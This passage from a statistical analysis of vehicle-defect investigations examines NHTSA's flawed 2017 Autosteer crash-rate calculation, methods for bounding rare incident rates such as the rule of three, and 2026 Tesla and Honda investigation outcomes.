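| Installation mileage in Tesla's data | Cars | Deployments before | Miles before | Deployments after | Miles after |
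|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings, identical | 5,714 | 32 | 42.0 million | 64 | 52.8 million |
| Both readings, with a gap between them | 8,881 | 36 | 22.7 million | 45 | 63.2 million |
| Only the reading after | 14,260 | 15 | 0 | 46 | 78.4 million |
| Neither reading | 14,791 | 3 | 0 | 32 | 41.5 million |
| All cars, including 135 others | 43,781 | 86 | 64.8 million | 192 | 235.9 million |

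If a car in the third row had its first reading after installation at 10,000 miles, it could have driven up to 10,000 miles without Autosteer, but NHTSA entered zero. The agency still counted any airbag deployment during those miles. Across the third and fourth rows, it counted 18 deployments before Autosteer with no corresponding miles. Removing only those 18 lowers the rate before Autosteer from 1.33 to 1.05 and reduces the drop after installation from 39 percent to 22 percent.

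In the second row, NHTSA left out of both periods about 58 million miles that these cars drove between the two readings. That is 2.6 times the mileage it counted for the same cars before Autosteer, so the omission raised the earlier rate much more than the later one. Nobody knows how many of the missing miles belong to each period, and the result for Autosteer depends on the split. If half belong to each, and the 18 unmatched deployments stay out, both rates come to about 0.72. Assigning all the miles to the later period gives a fall of 38 percent, and assigning them all to the earlier one gives a rise of nearly 50 percent.

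### How far the recalculation goes

Only the 5,714 cars in the first row had complete mileage data. Their rate rose 59 percent after Autosteer was installed, from 0.76 to 1.21 deployments per million miles. Using a statistical model that adjusted for mileage, the firm also found that the odds of a deployment were 2.4 times higher with Autosteer.

This is weak evidence that Autosteer made driving more dangerous, and the firm did not treat it as proof. The cars were 13 percent of the total and may not have been typical. In the model, cars that had driven farther were less likely to have had a deployment. This is the opposite of what one would expect and suggests errors in the data, though it is possibly because a crash takes a car off the road for repairs. The data also left out any car wrecked before it could receive Autopilot, which would make the period before Autosteer look safer than it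 was and exaggerate the increase.

Other flaws pushed the result in Tesla's favor. The cars received automatic emergency braking and forward collision warning before Autosteer, so some of the miles counted before Autosteer came from cars without those features. The journalist Edward Niedermeyer raised this objection in 2017, and in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked* (2019) he pointed out that insurance researchers credited the two features with a 40 percent cut in frontal collisions. That is as large as the whole improvement NHTSA had reported.

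Both calculations also used all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on, as NHTSA acknowledged in a footnote. The comparison could therefore show only whether cars crashed less after gaining the option of Autosteer. To measure the effect of using Autopilot, investigators would have needed miles and crashes with the system on and off, on similar roads. The agency could also have asked for data on cars of the same models and years that never had Autopilot, to see how crash rates changed without it.

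The count of deployments may have been incomplete too. Quality Control Systems questioned how Tesla could have known about every airbag deployment, especially after high-speed crashes in rural areas with poor reception. In 2018 Tesla announced a new telemetry system for recording crashes, which suggests its earlier coverage had gaps.

### NHTSA's reply

Quality Control Systems requested the data on February 24, 2017. NHTSA promised a response by mid-April but sent none, and the firm sued on June 28. The agency refused the request in July, saying that release would probably cause Tesla "substantial competitive harm". After a court ruled against it, the government released the data on November 27, 2018, 677 days after publishing the claim.

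By May 2018 the agency was calling its own assessment of the crash rates "cursory". The firm invited the investigator and the reviewer on the case to discuss its findings, but neither responded. Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had posted the 40 percent figure, news outlets had reported that it vindicated Autopilot, and Tesla had cited it after later fatal crashes.

The conclusion and summary of the closing report base the decision on the absence of a design fault, Tesla's warnings to drivers, and a September 2016 update that switched Autopilot off for the rest of a drive if the driver ignored repeated alerts. Neither mentions the crash rate, and NHTSA might well have closed the case without calculating it. But the crash rate was the report's only evidence of how often people were getting hurt. It could not show that the risk was low, so on that evidence the closure was premature.

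Keeping the calculation secret also made it hard to correct. NHTSA could have published a table of the totals without revealing anything about individual cars, and anyone could then have spotted the 15 deployments in zero miles.

### Autopilot after 2017

The NTSB also investigated the Florida crash. According to Niedermeyer, it concluded in 2017 that Autopilot monitored drivers' attention too weakly and had no firm limits on where they could use it, and that both had contributed to the death. NHTSA had described these same features in its closing report, noting that the system would operate on any type of road, but found that Tesla appeared to have dealt with the unreasonable risk from misuse.

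NHTSA returned to the question in 2021 with a new preliminary evaluation, which it later upgraded to an engineering analysis, EA22002. This investigation included extensive crash analysis, vehicle tests and a study of how drivers behaved, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). On December 12, 2023, after discussions with the agency, Tesla recalled every model with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its recall report that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", a risk NHTSA had considered settled in 2017.

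Tesla delivered the remedy as an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or nearly 99 percent, had it by the end of 2025. The completion rate measures only how many cars received the software. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the engineering analysis and opened a recall query, RQ24009, because it had doubts about whether the remedy worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that there had been at least 20 crashes in cars with the update. In NHTSA's tests with the camera obscured, updated cars began warning drivers no differently from cars without the update.

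The 20 crashes cannot show whether the update worked, because NHTSA gave no figure for miles driven on Autopilot before or after it. The test result is stronger evidence because it directly concerns what the update was supposed to change. NHTSA does not appear to have published a document closing the query, so the query is probably still open more than two and a half years later.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found three more fatal US crashes for which NHTSA's files list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, as engaged. The public records are partly redacted, since the Standing General Order lets a company ask NHTSA to withhold its account of what happened, the system version, and whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for. Without those details or the miles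 driven, outsiders cannot tell whether the three crashes had a common cause or whether fatal crashes are becoming more frequent per mile.

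## What few or no incidents can prove

Investigators cannot be sure of the true incident rate when incidents are few, even with a complete count and accurate mileage, because chance has a large effect on small numbers. Suppose a fault causes an average of one crash per million miles. A fleet that drives a million miles has a 37 percent chance of no crashes, a 37 percent chance of one, and a 26 percent chance of two or more. If the fleet has no crashes, investigators might think the fault harmless. They cannot determine the true rate from that record, but they can work out which rates are implausible.

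### The rule of three

Let r be the chance of an incident in one use of a product, and n the number of uses so far. The chance of no incident in one use is 1 − r, so the chance of none in all n uses is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718 and rn is the expected number of incidents.

By convention, statisticians treat a rate as implausible if it would produce so clean a record less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the chance to exactly 5 percent gives the highest rate that survives:

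e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 uses without an incident, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the incident rate. Investigators who always use this rule will set the bound at or above the true rate in at least 95 percent of cases. The 95 percent is not the probability that the rate in a particular case is below the bound.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when a colleague reported operations with no deaths or complications. They credited the rule to the statistician James Hanley and recommended it for groups of more than 30 patients. At 30 patients, it gives an upper bound on the risk of 10 percent, compared with an exact figure of 9.5 percent.

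The same reasoning works when there have been incidents. If m is the expected number of incidents, the chance of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m), and the chance of at most two is e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2). These chances equal 5 percent when m is 4.74 and 6.30, respectively.

| Incidents in n uses | Observed rate | 95 percent upper bound | Bound divided by observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.00/n | |
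| 1 | 1/n | 4.74/n | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2/n | 6.30/n | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3/n | 7.75/n | 2.6 |
| 10 | 10/n | 16.96/n | 1.7 |

After one incident, the true rate could plausibly be almost five times the observed rate. Scholz (2007) calls such bounds exact because they reach at least the stated confidence whatever the true rate is. Some tables, such as the one in *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution*, give higher limits of 3.69, 5.57 and 7.22 for none, one and two incidents. Those limits are two-sided, so they split the 5 percent chance of error between the true rate being above the interval and being below it. An investigator deciding whether to close a case mainly worries that the rate is too high, so one-sided bounds are the natural choice.

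The 3/n bound covers only the incidents that investigators would have heard about. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* therefore advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, in how many patients and for how long. If a share s of incidents reaches investigators, the upper bound on the incident rate after n uses with no reports is 3/(sn). In the Tesla steering case, NHTSA's complaint system held about 5 percent of the known reports. If s is 5 percent, the bound is 60/n.

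### When use grows

Suppose people have used a new product 10,000 times without an incident. The upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 10,000, so an investigator can expect at most about three incidents in the next 10,000 uses, and closing the case may look reasonable. If wider sales then lead to 10 million uses, the same bound allows about 3,000 incidents. If people had used the product a million times without an incident before the case was closed, the bound would have allowed only about 30 incidents in those 10 million uses.

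Exposure can grow quickly. Waymo (2026) analyzed more than 220 million driverless miles through the end of March 2026, and by the end of June the total had grown by almost a quarter, to 271.3 million. A closure that relied on the March figure would have been out of date within three months.

The 3,000 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because its high estimates mislead people who combine or compare risks. If a machine's ten parts have each gone 10,000 uses without failing, adding their upper bounds gives 30 in 10,000 for the machine. But the machine itself has also gone 10,000 uses without failing, so its upper bound is 3 in 10,000. In a comparison, a product with no incidents in 1,000 uses has an upper bound 63 times higher than a product with one incident in 100,000, mostly because the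 first product has been used much less.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance for side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. Under this guidance, companies should estimate a side effect's frequency as 3/n, where n is the number of trial patients, rather than use the rate of voluntary reports. The review warns that 3/n can make a side effect look more common than it is, but a count of voluntary reports can make it look far rarer.

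### Wear, early failure and shared causes

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent events and a constant probability. Products often violate both conditions.

A clean record in a young fleet, even a large one, gives little information about faults that come with age, because parts that wear out become more likely to fail as they get older. If 10,000 cars have each covered 20,000 miles without a failure of a particular part, the upper bound on the expected number of failures over that distance is three. If the failure rate is constant, the bound rises to about 15 by 100,000 miles. But if the chance of having failed grows with the cube of the mileage, as it could for a part that fatigues, it will be 125 times higher at 100,000 miles than at 20,000, and the bound will be about 370.

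Some faults appear early instead. The two Tesla steering wheels came off within 400 miles because workers had left out a bolt. NHTSA could reasonably expect no more to come off as the fleet doubled its mileage, because almost every car had already been driven well past the distance at which a missing bolt would make the wheel come off. If wheels had come off at a constant rate per mile, the agency would have expected about two more.

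Shared causes reduce the number of independent observations. Suppose people use a product 10,000 times over 30 days without a failure, and it can fail only when a central server goes down, which affects everyone. The investigator has only 30 independent observations, one per day, so the upper bound on the chance of failure is about 10 percent per day. The same problem arises when a software update or unusual weather can affect a whole fleet.

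### Why "no significant increase" can mean very little

Waymo uses a school exam to illustrate the weakness of small samples. In a district, 300 of 1,000 students fail, and in one class 10 of 20 do. At the district's rate the class would have had six failures, but a standard statistical test does not find the difference significant. That result does not prove that the class is doing as well as the others.

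Investigators can mistake a lack of data for evidence of safety when they close a case because the suspect product shows no significant increase in incidents. A significance test starts from an assumption, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely under it. If investigators assume that the product is safe, a lack of data leaves that assumption in place. They can instead assume that the incident rate is at or above an unacceptable threshold and close the case only when the data rule that out, which requires the upper confidence bound on the rate to fall below the threshold.

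Suppose a product's competitors have one serious incident per million miles, and the regulator would not accept twice that rate. The table shows how each test performs with two fleets. Power is the chance that a test rejects its null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false.

| | Fleet with 1 million miles | Fleet with 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents expected at the competitors' rate | 1 | 10 |
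| Incidents expected at twice that rate | 2 | 20 |
| **Assuming the product is safe** | | |
| Incidents needed to show an increase | 4 | 16 |
| Power to detect a doubled rate | 14 percent | 84 percent |
| **Assuming the product is unsafe** | | |
| Most incidents that permit closure | Closure impossible | 12 |
| Power to clear a product that matches its competitors | 0 | 79 percent |

With the small fleet, investigators who start by assuming the product is safe will miss a doubled incident rate 86 percent of the time. Investigators who start by assuming it is dangerous cannot close the case even with no incidents in a million miles, because the upper bound on the rate is still three per million. To rule out a doubled rate, they would need 1.5 million miles without an incident, and a product as safe as its competitors would achieve that only 22 percent of the time. If the large fleet has 14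 incidents, the increase is not statistically significant, but a doubled rate cannot be ruled out either.

When data are missing, the public bears the burden if a regulator assumes a product is safe, and manufacturers and investigators bear it if the regulator assumes danger. A regulator that assumes danger can reduce this burden by tolerating a higher incident rate when the possible injuries are minor, because it takes fewer miles of driving to show that the rate is below a higher threshold. It should set the threshold before seeing the data so that it can't pick one it knows the product will pass.

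### 275 million miles without a death

The best-known use of the reversed null hypothesis concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organization RAND, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. For a fleet with no deaths, the calculation is

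n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because even a good fleet may have a death in that distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would avoid one only 5 percent of the time. The chance is 9 percent for a fleet 20 percent safer and 74 percent for one 90 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20 percent improvement would take about 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of success and about 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. A 5 percent improvement would take 215 billion miles. They also noted that human driving keeps changing, so the benchmark changes during the test.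 They suggested that fewer miles might be enough if policymakers required only that the cars be at most slightly worse than human drivers.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND's estimates of billions of miles rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is weak against the 5 billion mile estimate, which implies about 43 deaths, more than the minimum of 30 that Kalra and Paddock set for using the approximation. The study also criticizes an estimate from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, and there the objection is stronger. Mobileye proposed 30 billion miles to show a 99.9 percent improvement, but a fleet that safe would average only about a third of a death over that distance.

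In 2016 the largest fleets were far from 275 million miles. Waymo had reached 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 and, at its stated pace of more than 4 million a week, would have passed 275 million in early July. That does not complete the proof, because the total cannot count as death-free. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, as it considers its mileage too low for a statistical comparison. One death would raise the required distance to 435 million miles, and two to 578 million. The miles also cover several versions of the software, which may not share one constant rate. RAND's benchmark includes motorcycles and highways, whereas Waymo's own comparisons cover passenger vehicles on surface streets.

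The same mileage is much stronger evidence about less rare outcomes. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95 percent reduction, which implies about three crashes against an expected 58. With three events, the upper bound is 7.75 crashes, or about 13 percent of the human rate. Under-reporting and differences in where people drive could shift that figure, but only very large errors would remove the advantage.

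Results for single cities show how much depends on exposure. Waymo had no crashes of this severity in three of its cities.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles the record shows a crash rate less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta the record does not even rule out a rate above the human one, because human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance. In Austin it narrowly rules that out, but not if the two-sided limit of 3.69 is used.

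### Comparing similar products

Investigators often compare a suspect product with its competitors, which helps when incidents also happen without any defect. A safety study of the painkiller methoxyflurane, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, planned to follow 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver problems, the upper bound on the rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems in a group that size even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of similar size that did not receive it.

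Small numbers limit these comparisons too. Suppose a suspect car model has had five brake failures and a comparison model has had two over the same total distance. If the models were equally reliable, the suspect model would still have at least five of the seven failures 23 percent of the time. If there were only five failures, the chance that the suspect model would have all of them would be 3 percent.

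Collecting more data on competing products reduces the uncertainty of a comparison only up to a point. Waymo tested this by comparing its record of 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles with varying amounts of human driving. Beyond about 100 million human-driven miles, the uncertainty hardly changed, because almost all of it came from Waymo's smaller fleet. An investigator with a few incidents in a new product usually has to wait for that product to accumulate more miles.

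Chance can also make a good product look bad. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's summary of the study by Teoh and his coauthors, reports that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than the human rate, though its overall rate was much lower. Because the Austin sample was small, that figure is a weak reason to pursue a case, just as a small clean record is a weak reason to close one.

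Comparisons have a further weakness. If several manufacturers buy the same faulty part, their products will have similar rates, and none will stand out.

### Using earlier evidence

Bayesian statistics lets investigators include what they knew before the first use, which the rule of three leaves out. They describe their initial uncertainty about the rate as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the data. Unlike a confidence bound, the result gives the probability that the rate is below some threshold.

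Suppose two investigators will each close a case if they are at least 95 percent sure that the rate is below one incident per million miles. Both have data from a million miles without an incident. Before seeing the data, the optimist expects about 0.5 incidents per million miles because the part served well in an earlier model. The skeptic expects about 2 because a related part failed. Each represents this initial view with an exponential distribution, which makes low rates more likely than high ones.

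With this kind of prior, expecting an average of 0.5 incidents per million miles has the same effect as having already seen 2 million incident-free miles, and expecting 2 has the same effect as having seen half a million. Adding the million real miles gives the optimist 3 million and the skeptic 1.5 million. The probability that the rate is below the threshold is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 percent, for the optimist and 1 − e^(−1.5), or 78 percent, for the skeptic.

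| | Optimist | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents per million miles, before the data | 0.5 | 2 |
| Probability that the rate is below the threshold, before the data | 86 percent | 39 percent |
| Probability after a million clean miles | 95 percent | 78 percent |
| Decision | Close | Keep open |

The skeptic would need 2.5 million miles without an incident to close the investigation. With 20 million miles of data, the skeptic and the optimist would almost always agree, but when data are sparse, the decision depends largely on the prior. A manufacturer that wants the investigation closed has an interest in the optimist's prior, so a regulator that uses this method should publish its own prior and show how the decision changes under others.

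Using a prior meant to express no opinion does not avoid the problem, because such priors can give conflicting results. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that after no incidents, a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives an upper bound of 3.0/n, the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9/n. The paper also warns that a deliberately cautious bound can backfire in later calculations, and concludes that "It is better to be candid than conservative". This argument is good for a regulator with relevant evidence, such as a test of the part or a long record from an earlier model. It is less helpful for a new kind of product, for which any prior is partly a guess.

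*The First Positive* (2000) applies the Bayesian method to a test for a serious genetic disorder that has not yet given a false positive. If the disorder affects one person in 10,000 and the test has correctly cleared 1,000 healthy people, a flat prior gives an expected false-positive rate of about 1 in 1,000, so false positives would outnumber true ones by about ten to one. A doctor who assumed the false-positive rate was zero would wrongly tell the first patient with a positive result that they certainly had the disorder.

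### Looking at the data more than once

Regulators rarely examine a case just once. Investigators receive new reports every week and may stop when the figures look good, which raises the error rate above the stated 5 percent. Suppose the unacceptable rate is one incident per million miles, a product's true rate is exactly that, and an investigator plans to close the case as soon as the upper bound on the rate falls to that threshold. With no incidents, that happens at 3.00 million miles, and the chance of wrongly closing the case there is 5 percent. With one incident, it happens at 4.74 million miles, and with two, at 6.30 million. The chance of a wrong closure at one of these three points is 9.4 percent, and it keeps rising with further checks.

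The timing of the count can also bias the upper bound on the defect rate upward, which makes it safe but higher than necessary. Decision Science News simulated a count that stopped halfway to the first defect, and almost all the upper bounds were above the true rate.

Monitoring many products at once creates false alarms. If a regulator monitors 1,000 harmless models and expects an average of 0.1 reports about each, about five of them will have two or more reports by chance. The reports that prompted an investigation are poor evidence of a model's true incident rate because the regulator chose the model for having them. Investigators can use those reports to form a suspicion and then count only later incidents and miles, provided that publicity about the case does not inflate the new count.

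To limit wrong closures, a regulator can fix the number of data reviews in advance and require stronger evidence at each one. With five planned reviews and a 1 percent error rate at each, the total chance of a wrong closure cannot exceed 5 percent. The upper bound on the incident rate after n miles without an incident then rises from 3/n to 4.6/n, so the regulator needs about 50 percent more miles to close the same case.

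## Vehicles: weighing severity against frequency

An upper bound on an incident rate helps an investigator only if they know what rate would be too high, which depends on how badly the fault can hurt people. Drivers can tolerate a flickering dashboard light far more often than failing brakes. NHTSA's defects office weighs frequency against severity in a grid called a risk matrix. The agency has published one generic example of the matrix, and several of its 2026 decisions suggest how it weighs the two when it closes a case.

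### The risk matrix

The generic matrix in NHTSA's 2020 guide has five levels of severity and five of frequency, with 1 the lowest of each.

| Severity level | Warning to the driver | Possible injury | Frequency 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Poor or none | Severe or fatal | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| 4 | Poor or none | Moderate | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
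| 3 | Good or reasonable | Severe or fatal | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Good or reasonable | Moderate | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| 1 | Not considered | Minor | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

NHTSA grades injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, with 6 for injuries that doctors generally cannot treat. The agency treats grade 1, such as a small cut, as minor, grade 2 as moderate, and grade 3 and above, including death, as severe. Detectability is whether a typical driver would notice a problem from a warning light, an odd noise or a change in how the car handles. It can outweigh severity. A fault that gives no warning and could cause a moderate injury sits at level 4, one level above a fault that could kill but gives good warning.

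The colors follow a rule that NHTSA does not state. If the severity and frequency levels add up to 6, the color is yellow. A higher total is red and a lower total is green, so one step up in severity offsets one step down in frequency. Regardless of frequency, the most severe faults are at least yellow, and faults that cause only minor injuries are at most yellow.

NHTSA's matrix marks the colors as G, Y and R without a key. Presumably a red issue should be investigated, a yellow one needs discussion and a green one can wait. The agency labels the matrix "pre-investigative" and uses it to rank issues and allocate staff, so a color informs the decision to open a case but does not determine it. The guide does not apply the colors to closing a case. The closing resumes for Tesla cases in 2026 give frequency and severity as reasons but do not mention a matrix.

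Outsiders also cannot tell which frequency column a fault belongs in, because NHTSA does not publish the cut-offs between levels. The agency measures frequency as a normalized rate, based on the number of incidents in a defined period. It has separate matrices for hazards such as loss of steering and for parts such as service brakes, each with its own frequency levels. The generic matrix gives the same yellow to an undetectable, potentially fatal fault at frequency level 1 and to a fault that causes minor injuries at level 5. If each level stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, the agency is treating the first fault as 10,000 times as serious as the second, but if each level stands for a threefold increase, it is treating it as 81 times as serious.

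### Three Tesla decisions

In the first half of 2026, NHTSA ended preliminary evaluations of three driver-assistance problems in Teslas, including the one on Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility.

| | Unexpected braking (PE22002) | Actually Smart Summon (PE24033) | FSD in poor visibility (PE24031) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 695,000 | 2,585,000 | 2,410,002 |
| Reports | 25,900 | 159 | 9 |
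| Reports per 100,000 vehicles | 3,727 | 6.2 | 0.37 |
| Crashes | 0 | 97 | 9 |
| Deaths | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decision | Closed June 29 | Closed April 3 | Upgraded March 18 |

Per vehicle, reports of unexpected braking were about 10,000 times as common as reports of the visibility problem, yet NHTSA moved only the visibility case forward.

Drivers call unexpected braking "phantom braking". In NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), the typical car was traveling at highway speed and lost 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds with nothing ahead of it. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes. Investigators identified no collisions.

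If severity means the harm that has happened, phantom braking belongs on the matrix's bottom row, where even the highest frequency is rated only yellow. If it means the harm that could happen, the fault belongs much higher, because the car brakes without warning the driver and someone following too closely could run into it. NHTSA closed the case citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers", so it gave most weight to the harm that had happened.

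That choice is reasonable with so many reports. With no collisions in 25,900 reports, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one collision per 8,600 reports. The physics also supports it for most traffic. A car that loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds comes about 22 feet closer to a vehicle behind it that does not slow down. At 70 miles per hour, a driver keeping a two-second gap is about 205 feet back and has time to react, but a driver only half a second behind has about 51 feet. The events also varied widely in severity. Losing 20 miles per hour in one second is close to emergency braking.

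The count of zero collisions could be slightly too low. A driver who hits the car in front usually gets the blame, and the Tesla's owner might not connect the crash with the software. NHTSA should still have learned of the most serious crashes of this kind through the Standing General Order.

Reports had also fallen, from hundreds in early 2022 to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA noted that complaints had risen around a Tesla recall, the opening of the investigation and news stories, so fading publicity may explain part of the decline. Tesla had released two updates aimed at the problem, in February and March 2022, but the agency did not credit them in its decision and recorded the case as closed without action by the manufacturer. The investigation had been open for 1,594 days, while the target was 120.

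The three counts cover very different events. A report of phantom braking usually came from a startled driver, and a Summon report usually described a scrape. In the visibility case, seven of the nine incidents reached NHTSA through the Standing General Order or the news media, which mostly cover serious crashes. Nobody counted the times when FSD lost sight of the road and the driver took over safely. The true rate of the fault is therefore much higher than 0.37 per 100,000 vehicles, and the share of such crashes that kill someone is probably much lower than one in nine.

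The death still matters more than the low count. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, FSD did not warn the driver about the poor visibility until just before impact, if at all. A potentially fatal fault that gives almost no warning belongs on the matrix's top row, which turns red at frequency level 2. Upgrading the investigation also commits the agency only to more work, so it requires much weaker evidence than a recall order.

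### Testing the Summon closure

NHTSA closed the Summon case because of "low incident occurrence and low incident severity". The figures it gave support low severity better than low occurrence.

On frequency, NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) reports only that a "fraction of 1%" of "millions" of sessions led to an incident. If "millions" means two million, any number of incidents below 20,000 would fit that description, including the 159 that investigators found, so it gives no usable rate. NHTSA also did not say what rate it would have considered too high, or compare Summon with people parking their own cars. That comparison would have been difficult because drivers rarely report hitting a post.

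None of the 97 Summon crashes injured anyone, but by the rule of three, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 3 percent of crashes. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 crashes without an injury.

Even the 3 percent applies only to crashes like those that have already happened. The cars mostly hit parking gates, parked cars and short bollards, usually early in a session and often while reversing. None of the reports involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. They are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a car moved toward a small child, who may be no taller than a bollard. NHTSA found that the app did not give users a complete view around the car, so the user might not see the child either. Tesla's software may well recognize people more reliably than posts, but the agency gave no evidence on that.

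The agency could have made a stronger argument from its own figures. With no known injuries among 2,585,000 cars, the upper bound is about 1.2 injuries per million cars over the period that the reports cover. Calculating this bound doesn't require a count of sessions, and it reflects the risk to pedestrians from the way owners actually used the feature. It depends on injuries being reported, but an injured person is far more likely to complain or sue than an owner with a scraped bumper. If only half of the injuries had been reported to NHTSA or Tesla, the bound would still be 2.3 per million cars. It would rise if owners began to use Summon much more often.

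Other facts support the closure. The cars moved at parking speed, the user could stop them from the phone, and no crash set off an airbag or left a car needing a tow. Tesla also changed the software six times:

- Two updates on January 15, 2025, nine days after the case opened, improved the detection of blocked cameras.
- Two more, on January 20 and 30, made the software less likely to miss snow or condensation on a camera.
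- One on February 6 improved the response to moving gates.
- One on November 20 added a second neural network for detecting objects.

All the affected cars received the software updates. NHTSA linked them to only three crashes and did not report how many incidents happened after the last update. Software fixes can fail, and NHTSA suspects that one meant to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses did (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). The updates therefore make the closure more reassuring, but by an unknown amount.

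NHTSA also reserved the right to act again, which is more useful if the agency hears about serious crashes. Tesla intends Summon for parking lots and private property, but the Standing General Order covers crashes on public roads, so NHTSA might learn of an injury in a private lot only through a complaint or a lawsuit. On the available evidence, the closure looks sound, though NHTSA could have published stronger reasons for it.

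### Gaps in Tesla's crash records

Tesla's data were also a problem in the visibility case, and there NHTSA treated the problem as a reason to continue investigating. Counting crashes with FSD engaged requires records that show which system was on and contain enough data to analyze each crash. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its data and labeling had prevented it from identifying and analyzing these crashes uniformly. NHTSA concluded in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) that this could have led to under-reporting over parts of the period.

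The nine incidents are therefore a minimum. Even with complete records, the 95 percent upper bound on the expected number of incidents would be nearly 16. If Tesla's labels had let it find only half of the crashes, the bound would be about 31. Investigators cannot estimate the missing share from the crashes Tesla found, so they need to look at how it searched.

Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 28, 2023 to NHTSA under the Standing General Order on June 27, 2024, so the agency went seven months without the report. NHTSA did not accuse Tesla of reporting late, and the company may have learned of the crash only shortly before filing. The day after it filed, Tesla began developing an update to the system that detects poor visibility.

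Tesla's fix was also less reassuring than in the Summon case. By the company's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine incidents if the cars had had it. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. Tesla had also stated publicly in April 2025 that a new method of processing camera images, which it called "direct photon counting", eliminated the effect of glare, but the agency had no details of that method's deployment either.

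Investigators also found a pattern in the crashes. Tesla removed radar from its cars in stages from mid-2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone. In each of the additional crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system either did not detect that its view was impaired or did not alert the driver in time, and it lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A shared mechanism makes a small number of crashes stronger evidence of a defect, because it suggests that the same failure could recur in any car with the same cameras and software.

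NHTSA's engineering analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla another request for data (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

### Four Honda cases

Missing reports can matter even more when a case starts with a few owner complaints. Four recent cases about Honda vehicles, including Acuras, ended differently.

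| | Vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | All known reports | Reports per 100,000 vehicles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acura ILX brakes, 2019–2020 models | 22,146 | 6 | 226 | 1,020 | Recall |
| Odyssey side airbags, 2018–2022 models | 441,002 | 39 | 170 | 39 | Recall |
| Odyssey airbags, 2011–2017 models | 806,963 | 10, cited in a petition | Unknown | At least 1.2 | Petition closed |
| Ridgeline rear-view cameras, 2017–2019 models | 129,092 | 1 | 14 | 11 | Closed after tests |

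NHTSA opened the Acura case, PE25015, in October 2025 based on four complaints (*Loss of braking force*, 2025). Drivers reported that the brake pedal had gone to the floor with a loss of braking force. According to the agency's opening summary, reproduced on the website CarComplaints, the fault had "no detectability prior to the occurrence" (*Loss of braking force*, 2025), which puts it in one of the top two rows of the matrix.

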